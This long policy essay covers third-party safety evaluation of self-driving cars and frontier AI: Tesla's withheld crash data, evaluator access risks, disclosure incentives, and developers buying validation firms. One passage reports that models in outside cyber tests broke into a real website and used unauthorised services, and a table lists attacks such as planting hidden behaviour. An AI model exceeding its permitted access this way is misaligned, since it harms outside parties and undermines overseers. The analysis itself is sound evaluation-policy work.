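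In May 2026 Tesla released descriptions of all 17 crashes reported for its robotaxi service, after withholding them for most of a year. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that most were not the fault of the automated system, though some were concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving.

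The driver-assistance reports remain heavily redacted. Journalists at Electrek now match them to news stories about fatal crashes using the few details left, such as the city, the vehicle and the time. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes. The same month, Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that the public version of Tesla's reply to 21 questions from NHTSA about its new Cybercab contained no information.

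Tesla also claims confidentiality for its safety procedures. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because numerous Tesla crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. During the audit, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of a submission, partly because it showed how the company finds and investigates incidents in the field. An assessor would need to read that description to judge whether Tesla learns about its own failures in time.

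Much of developers' secrecy comes from fear of legal consequences, which is rarely a good reason for it, because courts and regulators are supposed to find out about dangerous products. Developers' best argument is that engineers write less frankly when any memo could end up in court, and a company whose engineers avoid writing things down will be worse at fixing faults. This is a reason to protect candid internal discussion, but not to leave facts out of a crash report.

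Many frontier AI developers face a similar risk because they have published safety frameworks that set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities. Hurel and colleagues cite research suggesting that outside evaluation can help companies comply with these frameworks, but an evaluator could also find that a company has broken its own rules.

### Theft and accidents

Developers of frontier models worry most about security. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, some from AI developers, to work out what could go wrong with each type of access. Google supported the project.

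| What the evaluator can do | What an attacker with the same access could do |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Train a copy on the answers, or find ways past the safeguards |
| Read the weights and activations | Steal the model, or design more precise attacks on it |
| Change the weights | Remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour |
| See training data and methods | Build a similar model, or tamper with future training data |
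| See internal test results | Learn which weaknesses to attack |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Steal or alter the model, and keep a way back in |

They judged permission to change a model to be the riskiest type of access, and prompting it and seeing test results to be the least risky, though no type was free of risk. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every type more dangerous, but both are familiar problems with established remedies, such as hardware security keys and automatic expiry dates.

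Some of the most informative safety tests need the riskiest access. Fine-tuning, for example, changes the model's weights. Using an isolated copy that never serves customers removes much of the danger of tampering, but someone could still steal the copy.

There is little evidence on how often evaluators cause such harm. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, accept that some of the threats are hypothetical, and take many of their examples from outside third-party evaluation. One is the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI secrets. The closest example is LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had sent out copies of the model, but an evaluator working on the developer's own machines would not need one.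 Companies disclose few security incidents, so the lack of known thefts by evaluators is only mildly reassuring.

In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) described two accidents during outside cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators tell a model to break into a simulated network and may switch off some of its safeguards to find out what it can do. Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to cut its test environment off from the internet but had set it up wrongly, leaving the connection open. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

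In the other case, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. It had not told them which uses were allowed. Models from OpenAI and another developer then used outside services in ways that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such events, two of which involved OpenAI's model. Its security monitoring picked up the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

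The risk fell mainly on outsiders, such as the owner of the website. OpenAI did not report that either evaluator had lost a model or leaked a company secret. Before agreeing to an evaluator's request to switch off any safeguards, a developer can therefore reasonably ask how the evaluator isolates and monitors its tests. OpenAI announced a review of how it decides on such requests and said it wanted to preserve the value of independent testing. It also wrote that security must improve both where developers build models and where evaluators test them.

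Security concerns justify setting conditions for deep access, and sometimes turning away an evaluator who can't meet them, but they don't justify refusing everyone. Hurel and colleagues themselves argue against a blanket restriction.

### Staff time and launch dates

An outside test takes up the time of the developer's busy staff, who have to set up accounts, explain the system, answer questions and check the draft report for mistakes. With closed driving software, the developer's engineers may also have to adapt it to run in a simulator. The burden can be large. The Cruise investigation, for example, took 88 interviews, several of them repeated, to establish mostly what the company had known and told people over a few weeks.

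Delaying a launch can cost even more. The company is ready to sell a model by the time the final version exists, so testing that version holds up the launch. If three evaluators need three weeks each, the launch slips by nine weeks when they work one after another, or by three when they work at the same time, but then the developer's staff have to deal with all of them at once. A developer can instead provide an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training), but further training may change the model's behaviour and make the findings out of date.

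These burdens are a fair reason to limit the number of evaluators and agree on a timetable. But a company sets its own launch date and can leave time for outside tests, as it presumably does for its own tests. The risk of delay also doesn't justify refusing tests of a product already on the market or withholding existing documents.

### Control over the findings

A company that tests its own product decides what to count. Tesla counts a crash as involving its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was on within five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. The shorter window can miss crashes in which the driver took over from the software shortly before impact. Tesla also compared crashes that set off the airbags in its own cars with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.

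Two senators complained about both choices in a letter to NHTSA that draws on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators are critics of Tesla, but their point about definitions is sound. An outside evaluator with the same raw data could use 30 seconds and a like-for-like comparison, and might well publish a less flattering number. NHTSA does not require manufacturers to submit their mileage or have their public safety claims independently checked, so Tesla has no federal obligation to allow such an evaluation.

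Developers also have fair concerns about sharing data. Evaluators make mistakes, and news reports often leave out the conditions of a test. OpenAI emphasised that the August tests used reduced safeguards, unlike its models' ordinary operation, and a reader who missed this would misjudge the product. An evaluator may also find a way around a model's safeguards, which nobody should publish before the developer has had time to fix it.

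It is reasonable for a developer to see a report in advance, correct factual errors, publish a reply and ask for a delay on dangerous details. It is not reasonable for a developer to have the power to suppress unwelcome conclusions, because readers could then no longer tell whether a good report meant a good result. Contracts between evaluators and developers differ in which of these powers they give the developer.

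### Evaluators who also work for competitors

There are few capable evaluators, so most work with several developers. Irregular's faulty environment led to related incidents with models from other companies, and AISI was testing models from at least two developers in the same exercise. In one of the AISI incidents, OpenAI's model reused an access credential that the other developer's model had left in public view. OpenAI did not report any company secrets passing between developers.

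Developers are more likely to worry about what evaluators remember. An evaluator who learns at one company how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests will still know it when visiting the next. A competitor can also buy the evaluator's firm. If another self-driving company had shared confidential designs with Trustworthy AI before Waymo bought it, the people who had studied those designs would have gone to work for a competitor.

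The risk that evaluators will carry confidential information from one developer to another justifies separate teams, separate storage and contracts that restrict how evaluators use what they learn, including after the evaluator is sold, but it is a poor reason to refuse every evaluator with other clients. An evaluator that served only one developer would depend on that developer for all its income and would have no other companies' systems for comparison. Some of what evaluators carry between companies is skill at finding faults, which benefits every developer they test.

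### Why evaluators keep their own tests secret

Evaluators also keep their test prompts secret, because a safety test becomes much less useful once the developer knows the questions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts in a test. If the developer gets hold of half of those prompts and trains the model to refuse them, the measured rate falls to about 5%, even if the model is no safer with any other prompt. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect text on a huge scale and a published test can end up in the training data by accident.

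Driving tests have the same weakness. If a test track always uses the same roundabout and child dummy, engineers can tune the car to pass without making it much better on other roads. Even an honest repair makes a test less informative. After Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout bug that outside testers had reported, passing in that situation again would have shown only that the repair worked.

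The developer and the evaluator each want to see the other's material without showing their own, which is hard to arrange. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator's questions pass through the developer's systems, which may record them. If the developer instead sends the model to the evaluator, the questions stay private but the evaluator has a copy of the weights. The developer may honestly promise not to look at the logs, or the evaluator not to copy the weights, but the other side can't easily check that the promise is kept. Special hardware and cryptography can reduce the need for such promises.

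Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts should require evaluators to destroy data after the test, which protects the developer from leaks. But an evaluator who has deleted the transcripts can't defend a finding that the developer disputes. If the questions stay secret too, outside readers can't judge whether the test was any good and have to trust the evaluator, much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

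### The case for relying on internal teams

Some developers would say that outsiders add little because their own staff know the system best. The premise is largely true. Hurel and colleagues accept that internal teams can see more of a model and know more about how people use it. An outsider with two weeks and a limited account may mistake a harmless quirk for a danger, or miss something an employee would notice at once. The internal team also has to fix whatever anyone finds, and black-box testing may not reveal the cause of a problem, as with OpenPilot's crashes in bright sun.

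This is a good reason for internal teams to do most of the testing, as they already do, but a company may not report the problems its teams find. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company's report to NHTSA still left it out. The failure came when the company decided what to report, so a better-informed internal team would not have helped.

Internal teams can also share blind spots. People who build a system tend to test for the problems they anticipated, and Hurel and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can make this worse despite good intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders can confirm that a developer's tests are sound, check its claims by independent methods, and add capacity it lacks. It holds that outside assessments should complement internal ones, not replace them, but this position doesn't settle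 how much outsiders need to see.

### Why voluntary disclosure can fail

Developers as a group would probably benefit if the public could trust their safety claims. But a company that opens its records bears the full burden itself, in staff time, legal risk and help to competitors, while the whole industry shares much of the added trust.

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that there are n developers, and that each one that discloses creates trust worth b to every developer, including itself, at a cost of c to itself. Disclosing pays for a single company only if b is greater than c. It pays for the group whenever nb is greater than c. Between those two points, where

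b < c < nb

every developer does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if all disclosed.

Suppose there are five developers, and each disclosure gives every developer b = 2, while the company that discloses loses c = 6. If all five disclose, each nets 10 − 6 = 4. A company that stops disclosing while the other four continue gets 8, so it is tempted to stop. If the others reason the same way, no one discloses and each gets 0. A company that then discloses alone nets 2 − 6 = −4.

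Economists have a well-known argument for why companies might disclose safety data voluntarily. The safest company discloses to get credit for its record. The public then assumes that the silent companies are worse than average, so the next safest discloses to escape that suspicion, and so on until only the worst company is silent. This only works if people notice which companies are silent, know that those companies could have disclosed, and hold the silence against them.

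Companies that develop driving systems differ in how much safety data they disclose. Waymo publishes its mileage, and most large carmakers leave their crash descriptions readable. Tesla has for years kept secret nearly all descriptions of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems. It has faced a lawsuit, critical press coverage and a letter from two senators, and so far it evidently prefers this to disclosure. The public can't tell from the missing data whether Tesla is hiding a bad record. Its robotaxi reports turned out to be mostly favourable, so a company may withhold harmless information out of habit or caution.

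The argument also depends on disclosed figures being comparable, and they often aren't. In the IIHS study, only Waymo's mileage was available, so only Waymo risked a bad result and got credit for a good one. Companies that expect to do well are the most likely to accept that risk, so the published records probably make the industry look safer than it is.

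## How validation firms become suppliers and are bought

A firm that wants to judge driving software needs customers and access to the software, and few organisations besides developers can provide either. Such a firm therefore tends to end up selling test tools to the companies it had meant to judge, and one of them may want to buy it once it has a strong team. Waymo bought Trustworthy AI, the company behind the OpenPilot study, in 2021. In 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy one AI testing company and reportedly explored buying another.

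### From judging developers to supplying them

Few people will pay for an independent verdict. Passengers and pedestrians benefit from published tests of driverless cars, but hardly any would pay in advance for something they can read for free. Regulators could create a market by requiring such tests. In 2018, however, Colford wrote that no jurisdiction had yet done so for self-driving software, although NHTSA already rated new cars for crash protection. University teams can fund their work with public grants, as Liu and colleagues partly did, but a start-up with investors needs sales.

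Insurers are probably the most promising outside customers. They lose money when they misjudge a risk, and they don't need to publish what they learn. But an insurer doesn't have the driving software either, so it would have to ask the developer for a copy or persuade it to run the tests.

Developers have the software, a budget, and a constant need for testing, because their engineers keep changing the code and have to know whether each new version is worse than the last. A validation firm can meet that need by selling its search software instead of its verdicts. The developer's staff then run the tests on the developer's own computers, which solves the access problem because no secrets leave the company. The developer also gets the results and decides who else sees them.

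In the last step, a developer buys the firm. Suppose a validation firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from several developers, and its investors think the business is worth $10 million. One developer believes that having the team to itself would bring its launch forward by a month, which it values at $30 million. If it offers $20 million for the firm, both sides gain. The public loses an independent tester and the other developers may lose a supplier, but the price doesn't reflect those losses. A firm that is short of money, as young firms often are, may accept even less.

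### Trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI was already moving toward becoming a supplier before it was sold. In its 2019 test of OpenPilot, Norden and colleagues noted that nobody had released rigorous statistics on the system's safety, so the study gave the public something new. But much of what the paper lists as requirements for a good testing method would suit a developer better than an auditor. The method should keep pace with regular software updates, perhaps daily ones, and rank failures so that engineers know what to fix first. The paper also recommends the method for continuous integration, in which software is automatically retested whenever engineers change it, though this is of little use to someone who judges a finished version once.

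In a surviving copy of its website, Trustworthy AI made the same offer more directly, inviting customers to upgrade their testing infrastructure and promising to work with the simulators they already had. The product, TrustworthySearch, was an API that customers' own programs could call automatically. The website also advertised the OpenPilot study, and in one of its two testimonials, Craig Quiter of Deepdrive praised the "Comma work" as proof that the method could find likely failures. The independent evaluation was therefore also a product demonstration. That isn't improper, and a published test of a real system is much better evidence for a tool than a brochure.

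The other testimonial came from Michael Fischer, chief of innovation at Aioi Insurance Services USA. He said his company had looked at more than 20 simulation and safety products and was still gaining insights from its work with Trustworthy AI. So at least one organisation that did not develop self-driving cars saw a use for the firm. Fischer did not say how much Aioi paid, if anything, or whether the work involved testing any particular vehicle.

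The website announced the sale to Waymo without giving a date, price or reason. Two short biographies on The Org, *Aman Sinha* and *Justin Norden*, date it to 2021, and Sinha has worked at Waymo since July of that year. Norden's biography at Qualified Health, the healthcare AI company he now runs, confirms that Waymo was the buyer. None of these sources gives the terms, and Waymo does not appear to have published them.

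Waymo seems to have bought the firm mainly for its research talent, though this is a guess from job titles. The firm's website named three founders, a head of product and two advisers, John Duchi and Russ Tedrake, who had both helped write the 2018 paper on rare-event simulation. Sinha and Matthew O'Kelly, the founders in charge of the technology, went on to do research at Waymo. Norden, the chief executive, became a partner at a venture capital firm and later founded Qualified Health. The founders may have sold because developers wouldn't give them access, because too few customers paid, or because Waymo made a good offer.

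### Latent Logic

Waymo had already bought a small simulation company, Latent Logic, on 12 December 2019. Shimon Whiteson, an Oxford computer scientist, and João Messias had started the company in 2017. Latent Logic used imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy recorded human behaviour, to create virtual drivers, cyclists and pedestrians that self-driving developers could put into their simulators. Oxford University's Department of Computer Science's *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles* says that the founders, the chief executive and key engineers would join Waymo and stay in Oxford. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019) reports that Waymo did not disclose the price.

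Latent Logic made realistic simulated road users, which outside testers badly need. The weakest part of the OpenPilot study was its model of ordinary traffic, and Latent Logic could have helped to improve that model. The company was never an evaluator, so its sale did not end any independent testing, but afterwards its expertise belonged to one developer.

Britain's innovation agency, Innovate UK, had also given Latent Logic grants to join two multimillion-pound research projects on testing self-driving cars in simulation. SiliconANGLE thought the team would probably continue with both, since Waymo contributes to academic research, but Waymo had not promised this. Latent Logic's website was already offline by the day of the announcement.

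### Other firms in the same market

Other companies that sold test software for self-driving cars ended up in different places.

| Firm | What it sold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Software that searches a simulator for failures | Waymo bought it in 2021 |
| Latent Logic | Simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Waymo bought it in December 2019 |
| Five | A platform for developing and testing driving software, after it gave up plans for its own self-driving service | Bosch, a large maker of driver-assistance systems, bought it in 2022 |
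| Foretellix | Software that generates test situations and measures how much they cover | Nvidia, which sells driving systems, and a Toyota fund invested in 2023 |
| Applied Intuition | Simulation and test software | It bought Embark, a developer of self-driving trucks, in 2023 |

Foretellix and Applied Intuition avoided being taken over, but neither became an independent evaluator. Foretellix took money from companies that had their own driving systems. Applied Intuition became a developer itself. Its head of policy had called for outside validation of self-driving software in 2018, and five years later the company owned self-driving software that would need such validation.

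Three of these five firms were sold, but that doesn't show how often validation firms get bought, because the five are among the better-known ones and small companies that ran out of money and closed would be easy to miss. Selling to a larger company is also the usual way for investors in any technology start-up to get their money back. Showing that validation firms are especially likely to be bought by companies they might have judged would require comparing them with other start-ups, such as those that make sensors or maps. The table does support the narrower claim that none of the five made its living by publishing independent verdicts.

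### What changed after the sale to Waymo

A purchase can affect who sees the test results, whether competitors can still use the firm, and whether its staff keep publishing their methods and findings. The Trustworthy AI founders published research both before and after the sale, so outsiders can check some of these effects.

Before the sale, they published a method and an estimated failure rate for a named commercial product, Comma AI's OpenPilot. Anyone could read both, including Comma AI's competitors and customers.

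The year after, Sinha and O'Kelly wrote *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) with five Waymo colleagues, including Whiteson. The paper thus brought together people from both of the companies that Waymo had bought. The team wanted to know which recorded driving situations are most useful for training. They used short recordings from Waymo's fleet. Various development versions of Waymo's planning software had driven in simulations of these situations. The team trained a neural network to predict from a recording whether the software would cause a collision or a near miss. They then used the network's scores to pick out difficult situations and trained an experimental planner on more of them.

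The experimental planner was trained on only a tenth of the available data, chosen with gradually more weight on the hard cases. It collided in 1.25% of the test situations, compared with 1.46% for a version trained on all the data. The paper describes the method in detail, including the formula for choosing the training data. An outsider could copy the method but would not have the same data, which came from more than 14,000 hours of Waymo's driving.

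The paper does not report how often Waymo's own planning software failed in those simulations. The network's training set contained about 5,600 failures and 80,000 successes, but the ratio doesn't reflect the real failure rate because the team had first discarded most of the successes, cutting their number by several orders of magnitude. The difficulty scores can't be used to estimate the rate either, since a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a crash. The team deliberately left the scores uncalibrated because failures were so rare that calibration would have been numerically unstable.

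Three years earlier, the OpenPilot study had aimed to get a reliable number for such a rare event. At Waymo, the founders worked on a problem that needed only a ranking. Some of the paper's experiments even reuse importance sampling, the reweighting technique from the OpenPilot study, to train the planner. The founders had used the technique to measure risk and were now using it to reduce risk, as one would expect when researchers go to work for a developer.

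That is too few papers to prove much. They don't show that Waymo stopped anyone from publishing, and researchers change topics for many reasons. Waymo is also relatively open, publishing more about its crashes than most of its competitors. O'Kelly has continued to publish with academics, for example in *Active inference based modeling of human driver collision avoidance behavior* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues), a study of how people avoid crashes.

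The earlier methods also remained available. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites both the 2018 and the 2019 paper, and other researchers have since developed better searches of the same general kind. But the sale removed a team with the skill and freedom to test another company's product and publish the result. Because Waymo now owned it, the team could no longer do this as an independent evaluator, even if Waymo had encouraged it to try.

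It is unclear whether the acquisition hurt Waymo's competitors. Neither testimonial on Trustworthy AI's website came from a large developer, so perhaps none of them depended on the firm's software. If one did, it would have had to find another supplier or reveal its weaknesses to Waymo.

### What the team gained

The sale arguably made the founders' work more useful. As outsiders, they had chosen the weather probabilities for their simulations, but at Waymo they could use records of what the cars actually encountered. Outside testers have to guess how common different situations are, while Bronstein and colleagues could check a random sample of these records. In about half of the sample, no other road user was moving, and in another quarter the others were not necessarily close enough to matter.

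Insiders can also get problems fixed. A Waymo researcher who finds a dangerous situation can look at every part of the software and then talk to the engineer who wrote the relevant code. The founders could look at every part of OpenPilot only because its code was public.

The experimental planner had roughly 15% fewer collisions, which is modest evidence that this kind of research can make a car safer. The paper does not report whether any of the research was used in the cars that carry passengers. It is also hard to know what Trustworthy AI would have done if it had not been bought. The public lost a great deal if the company would have spent ten years publishing tests of every major system, but very little if it would have run out of money in 2022, in which case Waymo's passengers may have gained.

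### Deals in frontier AI

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo resembles the driving cases because Promptfoo also supplied test tools. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) describes a company founded in 2024 around an open-source program for checking how a language model responds to prompts. It later added a commercial platform, which developers and corporate security teams used to look for weaknesses in their own AI applications, such as leaks of private data. Because customers ran the tests and kept the results, Promptfoo was not an independent evaluator of frontier models, though such an evaluator could have used its tools.

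OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March without giving a price, and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had also said it would keep improving the open-source program. That promise matters to anyone who uses Promptfoo to test an application built on a competitor's model and would rather not rely on OpenAI. Even if OpenAI stopped developing the program, they could keep using the existing code and maintain it themselves, an option Latent Logic's customers did not have.

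Goodfire is a more important case because it works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks were about a purchase or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

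Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Neither company appears to have published an account, so the price and the reason for the refusal come from press reports. In November, OpenAI instead signed Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

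If the reports are right, they fit the idea that a developer may value the team more than the service. OpenAI could have hired Goodfire to study its models, and later did, but it first considered paying more than $5 billion for the whole company. The case also shows that a firm can refuse. Goodfire had investors and a growing reputation, so it could probably wait. Many evaluators would find it much harder to refuse a far smaller sum. A firm that has had one offer may also hope for another, which would make it awkward to write a critical report on the company that made the first. There is no evidence that this has influenced Goodfire.

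A purchase can also cut off a competitor's supplier. In May 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to buy Stainless, a maker of developer tools, for at least $300 million. Stainless supplied OpenAI, and the headline suggested that Anthropic could take it "off the table". Stainless doesn't test models for safety, but an AI developer could also buy a validation firm that its competitors use.

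This evidence does not show a wave of takeovers. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. It did not report how many of those 13 deals involved companies that tested AI systems, or how many of the buyers developed such systems.

### Investment, hiring and dependence on one client

A developer can gain influence over an evaluator without buying it. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so when Goodfire studies OpenAI's models, one of its backers is OpenAI's competitor. A small stake with no board seat probably makes little difference to the work, but it gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about what it shows Goodfire. A large stake can drive other clients away. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for many developers and also ran public tests of their models.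 Meta also hired Scale's chief executive. Google and OpenAI, which were Scale customers, soon moved to take their business elsewhere.

Hiring can have much the same effect as a purchase. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a London company whose software helped businesses evaluate language models, but did not buy the company. Humanloop's customers had to find another product. A developer can also hire a firm's staff gradually, which is unlikely to be reported as a takeover.

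Evaluators who move to a developer also lose the right to publish as they like. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An evaluator who joins a lab will see far more of those incidents than before but be much less free to discuss them publicly.

An evaluator who hopes to work at a company may avoid embarrassing it, even if they never end up working there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out the rules for its four outside assessors, has a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and the company it has assessed. This weakens the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but a wait of a few months is not much of a deterrent if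 the job there pays several times as much.

Dependence on one client is harder to see from outside. Suppose an evaluator has 20 employees and a single developer pays for 12 of them. If that contract ends, the evaluator must quickly replace most of its income or dismiss more than half its staff, and it can turn to only a handful of other frontier developers. The developer doesn't have to threaten anything, because everyone at the evaluator knows what losing the contract would mean. The firm is still formally independent, so readers of its reports would need to know where its money comes from to see the dependence.

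### Can ownership rules prevent this?

Nonprofit status is the simplest defence against a takeover. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who could accept an offer. Because their assets must serve their stated purpose, nobody at either organisation could get rich by selling it.

However, an evaluator's main asset is its staff, who can leave. A developer that wanted METR's skills could offer jobs to its best 20 researchers without buying the organization. Nonprofits usually struggle to match developers' salaries, and they can't offer shares that might one day be worth millions. An evaluator's nonprofit structure may not last either. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now does its business through a for-profit company, although its nonprofit foundation still controls it. Nonprofit evaluators also depend on developers for access as much as for-profit ones do, and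 they may depend on them for income too.

A validation company can instead use its ownership structure to guard against a takeover. DEKRA, the German inspection body, belongs to a registered association, so a carmaker can't simply buy up its shares. A younger evaluator could get some of the same protection by giving a trust or foundation a veto over any sale. This seems better than relying on the founders' good intentions, since founders can change their minds or fall out with their investors.

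Contracts can limit the damage when a validation firm is sold. Besides protecting a developer's confidential information, they could give the evaluator the right to publish any finished report before the sale goes through. Open-source tools such as Promptfoo's also help, because other testers can keep using them whoever owns the company.

Regulators or customers could also refuse to accept reports from an evaluator once a developer owns it. This would prevent those reports from passing as independent, but it wouldn't do much to discourage developers from buying evaluators. Waymo didn't need Trustworthy AI's independence and presumably would have paid the same without it.

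All of these rules make it harder for firms that test AI to raise money. Investors fund start-ups partly because a larger company may buy them later, and the most likely large buyers of these firms are AI developers. If a firm can't sell to them, its shares are worth less. A strict ban might therefore leave fewer evaluators, though those that remained would be safer from a takeover. That could still be worthwhile if governments, insurers or charities paid for more of the testing, because a firm with enough income from them would have less need of investors who expect a sale.

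## Outside checks that have lasted in autonomous driving

The best-known start-ups in driving validation became suppliers to developers or sold themselves to one. Four other kinds of outside check have lasted longer: audits that developers commission, studies of insurance claims, legal duties, and tests of cars bought from ordinary dealers. Evaluators with more access generally publish less.

### Audits that developers commission

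In October 2024, Gatik, an American company whose self-driving trucks carry goods between warehouses and shops, announced an outside review of its safety case. Unusually, it wrote that this review "must be completed and closed" before it could run trucks with nobody on board at scale. Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit* reported a firmer commitment, that Gatik would not operate driverless trucks on public roads at all until then. Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* reported that Gatik would also publish the findings, but Gatik promised only information on its progress in its own announcement.

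Gatik chose and hired two firms. Edge Case Research had already placed staff with Gatik to support development, testing and safety engineering, and Gatik was using an Edge Case template as the starting point for its safety case. Because Edge Case was helping to write the safety case, it could hardly judge it independently. TÜV SÜD was to do the independent assessment, which would cover six areas according to Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025): safe testing, safety culture, engineering quality, cybersecurity, vehicle safety, and compliance with UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products.

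Gatik announced the first results in April 2025 and then replaced the announcement with a corrected one. Gatik (2025) originally wrote that TÜV SÜD had independently validated its safety case evaluation and its functional safety work, which deals with faults in electronics and software. In the corrected version, Gatik (2025) wrote that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its approach to both, and called this "a preliminary assessment" and a "progress checkpoint". Gatik gave no reason for the changes. They matter because a company can have a sound approach, such as a good plan for testing brakes on wet roads, and still lack evidence that its trucks stop in time.

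Gatik began driverless operations in June 2025, two months after the preliminary review, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. Gatik (2026) said in January that it had launched after an independent review of "critical components" of its safety framework, and in March it called them "key components". It does not appear to have published TÜV SÜD's report or announced that the rest of the review was complete. Unless TÜV SÜD finished the work without announcing it, Gatik did not keep its promise as first stated. The promise in Gatik's own release covered only operation at scale. FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations* put the driverless fleet at just 10 trucks in January 2026, but Gatik itself described the operation as being at scale that month.

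Gatik also reported 60,000 driverless orders without incident by January, but its trucks had covered only a little over 10,000 driverless miles on public roads, or about a sixth of a mile per order. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one incident every 3,300 miles. The missing report evidently didn't deter investors. *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands* (Wasson, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had completed 85,000 driverless orders and raised another $200 million to expand from dozens of trucks to thousands.

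Waymo has hired TÜV SÜD too. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited two of its programmes over several months. One manages its safety case, and the other is remote assistance, in which staff give cars extra information about confusing situations. TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's programme for working with police and fire crews. The auditors read internal policies, interviewed employees and spent several days watching the remote assistance staff at work. Few outside testers get such outside-the-box access. Waymo reported that it had met every standard, but it published a summary of the results rather than the auditors' report.

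TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo builds and manages its safety case, not whether the case's conclusion is right. Within a year of the announcement, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). These events show that a successful audit of procedures is little evidence of what the cars will do, even if the auditors made no mistake, because a company can follow a good procedure and still miss a hazard.

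The choice of standard is another weakness. Two of the documents that TÜV SÜD used came from an industry consortium, so companies in the industry helped write the criteria. Waymo also promotes industry-wide safety standards, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that these favour a company with its long head start. They may still be good standards.

A developer that fails a commissioned audit doesn't have to tell anyone. It can fix the problems and request another audit, try a different auditor, or give up on being audited. If ten companies commissioned audits and four failed, the public might hear only about the six that passed. Commissioned audits are probably more useful to the developer, which learns what is wrong, than to an outsider trying to compare companies.

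### Insurance claims

Insurers have their own reason to find out how safe a car is, since they pay for many of its crashes. The best-known study involving an insurer is *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues. Three of its six authors came from Waymo and three from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. The study is therefore not independent, although Waymo did not produce the data on human drivers.

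Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports how its cars compared with human drivers on liability claims, in which someone demands compensation from the party they blame for a crash. The cars had driven 25.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. Over 25.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injuries. Waymo had nine and two, which is 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

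Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors, so comparing them with all human-driven cars, including old ones, might overstate their safety advantage. A second comparison therefore used human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically in an emergency. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%.

With only two injury claims, some of the result could be luck. If claims arise independently at a steady rate, a fleet that averages 6.3 claims over this distance would still have two or fewer about 5% of the time. Since 6.3 is 24% of the expected 26, the data are consistent with a true reduction as small as about 76%, which would still be very large, even before allowing for errors in the human baseline. Both injury claims were unresolved when the study came out, so Waymo might not have been liable for either.

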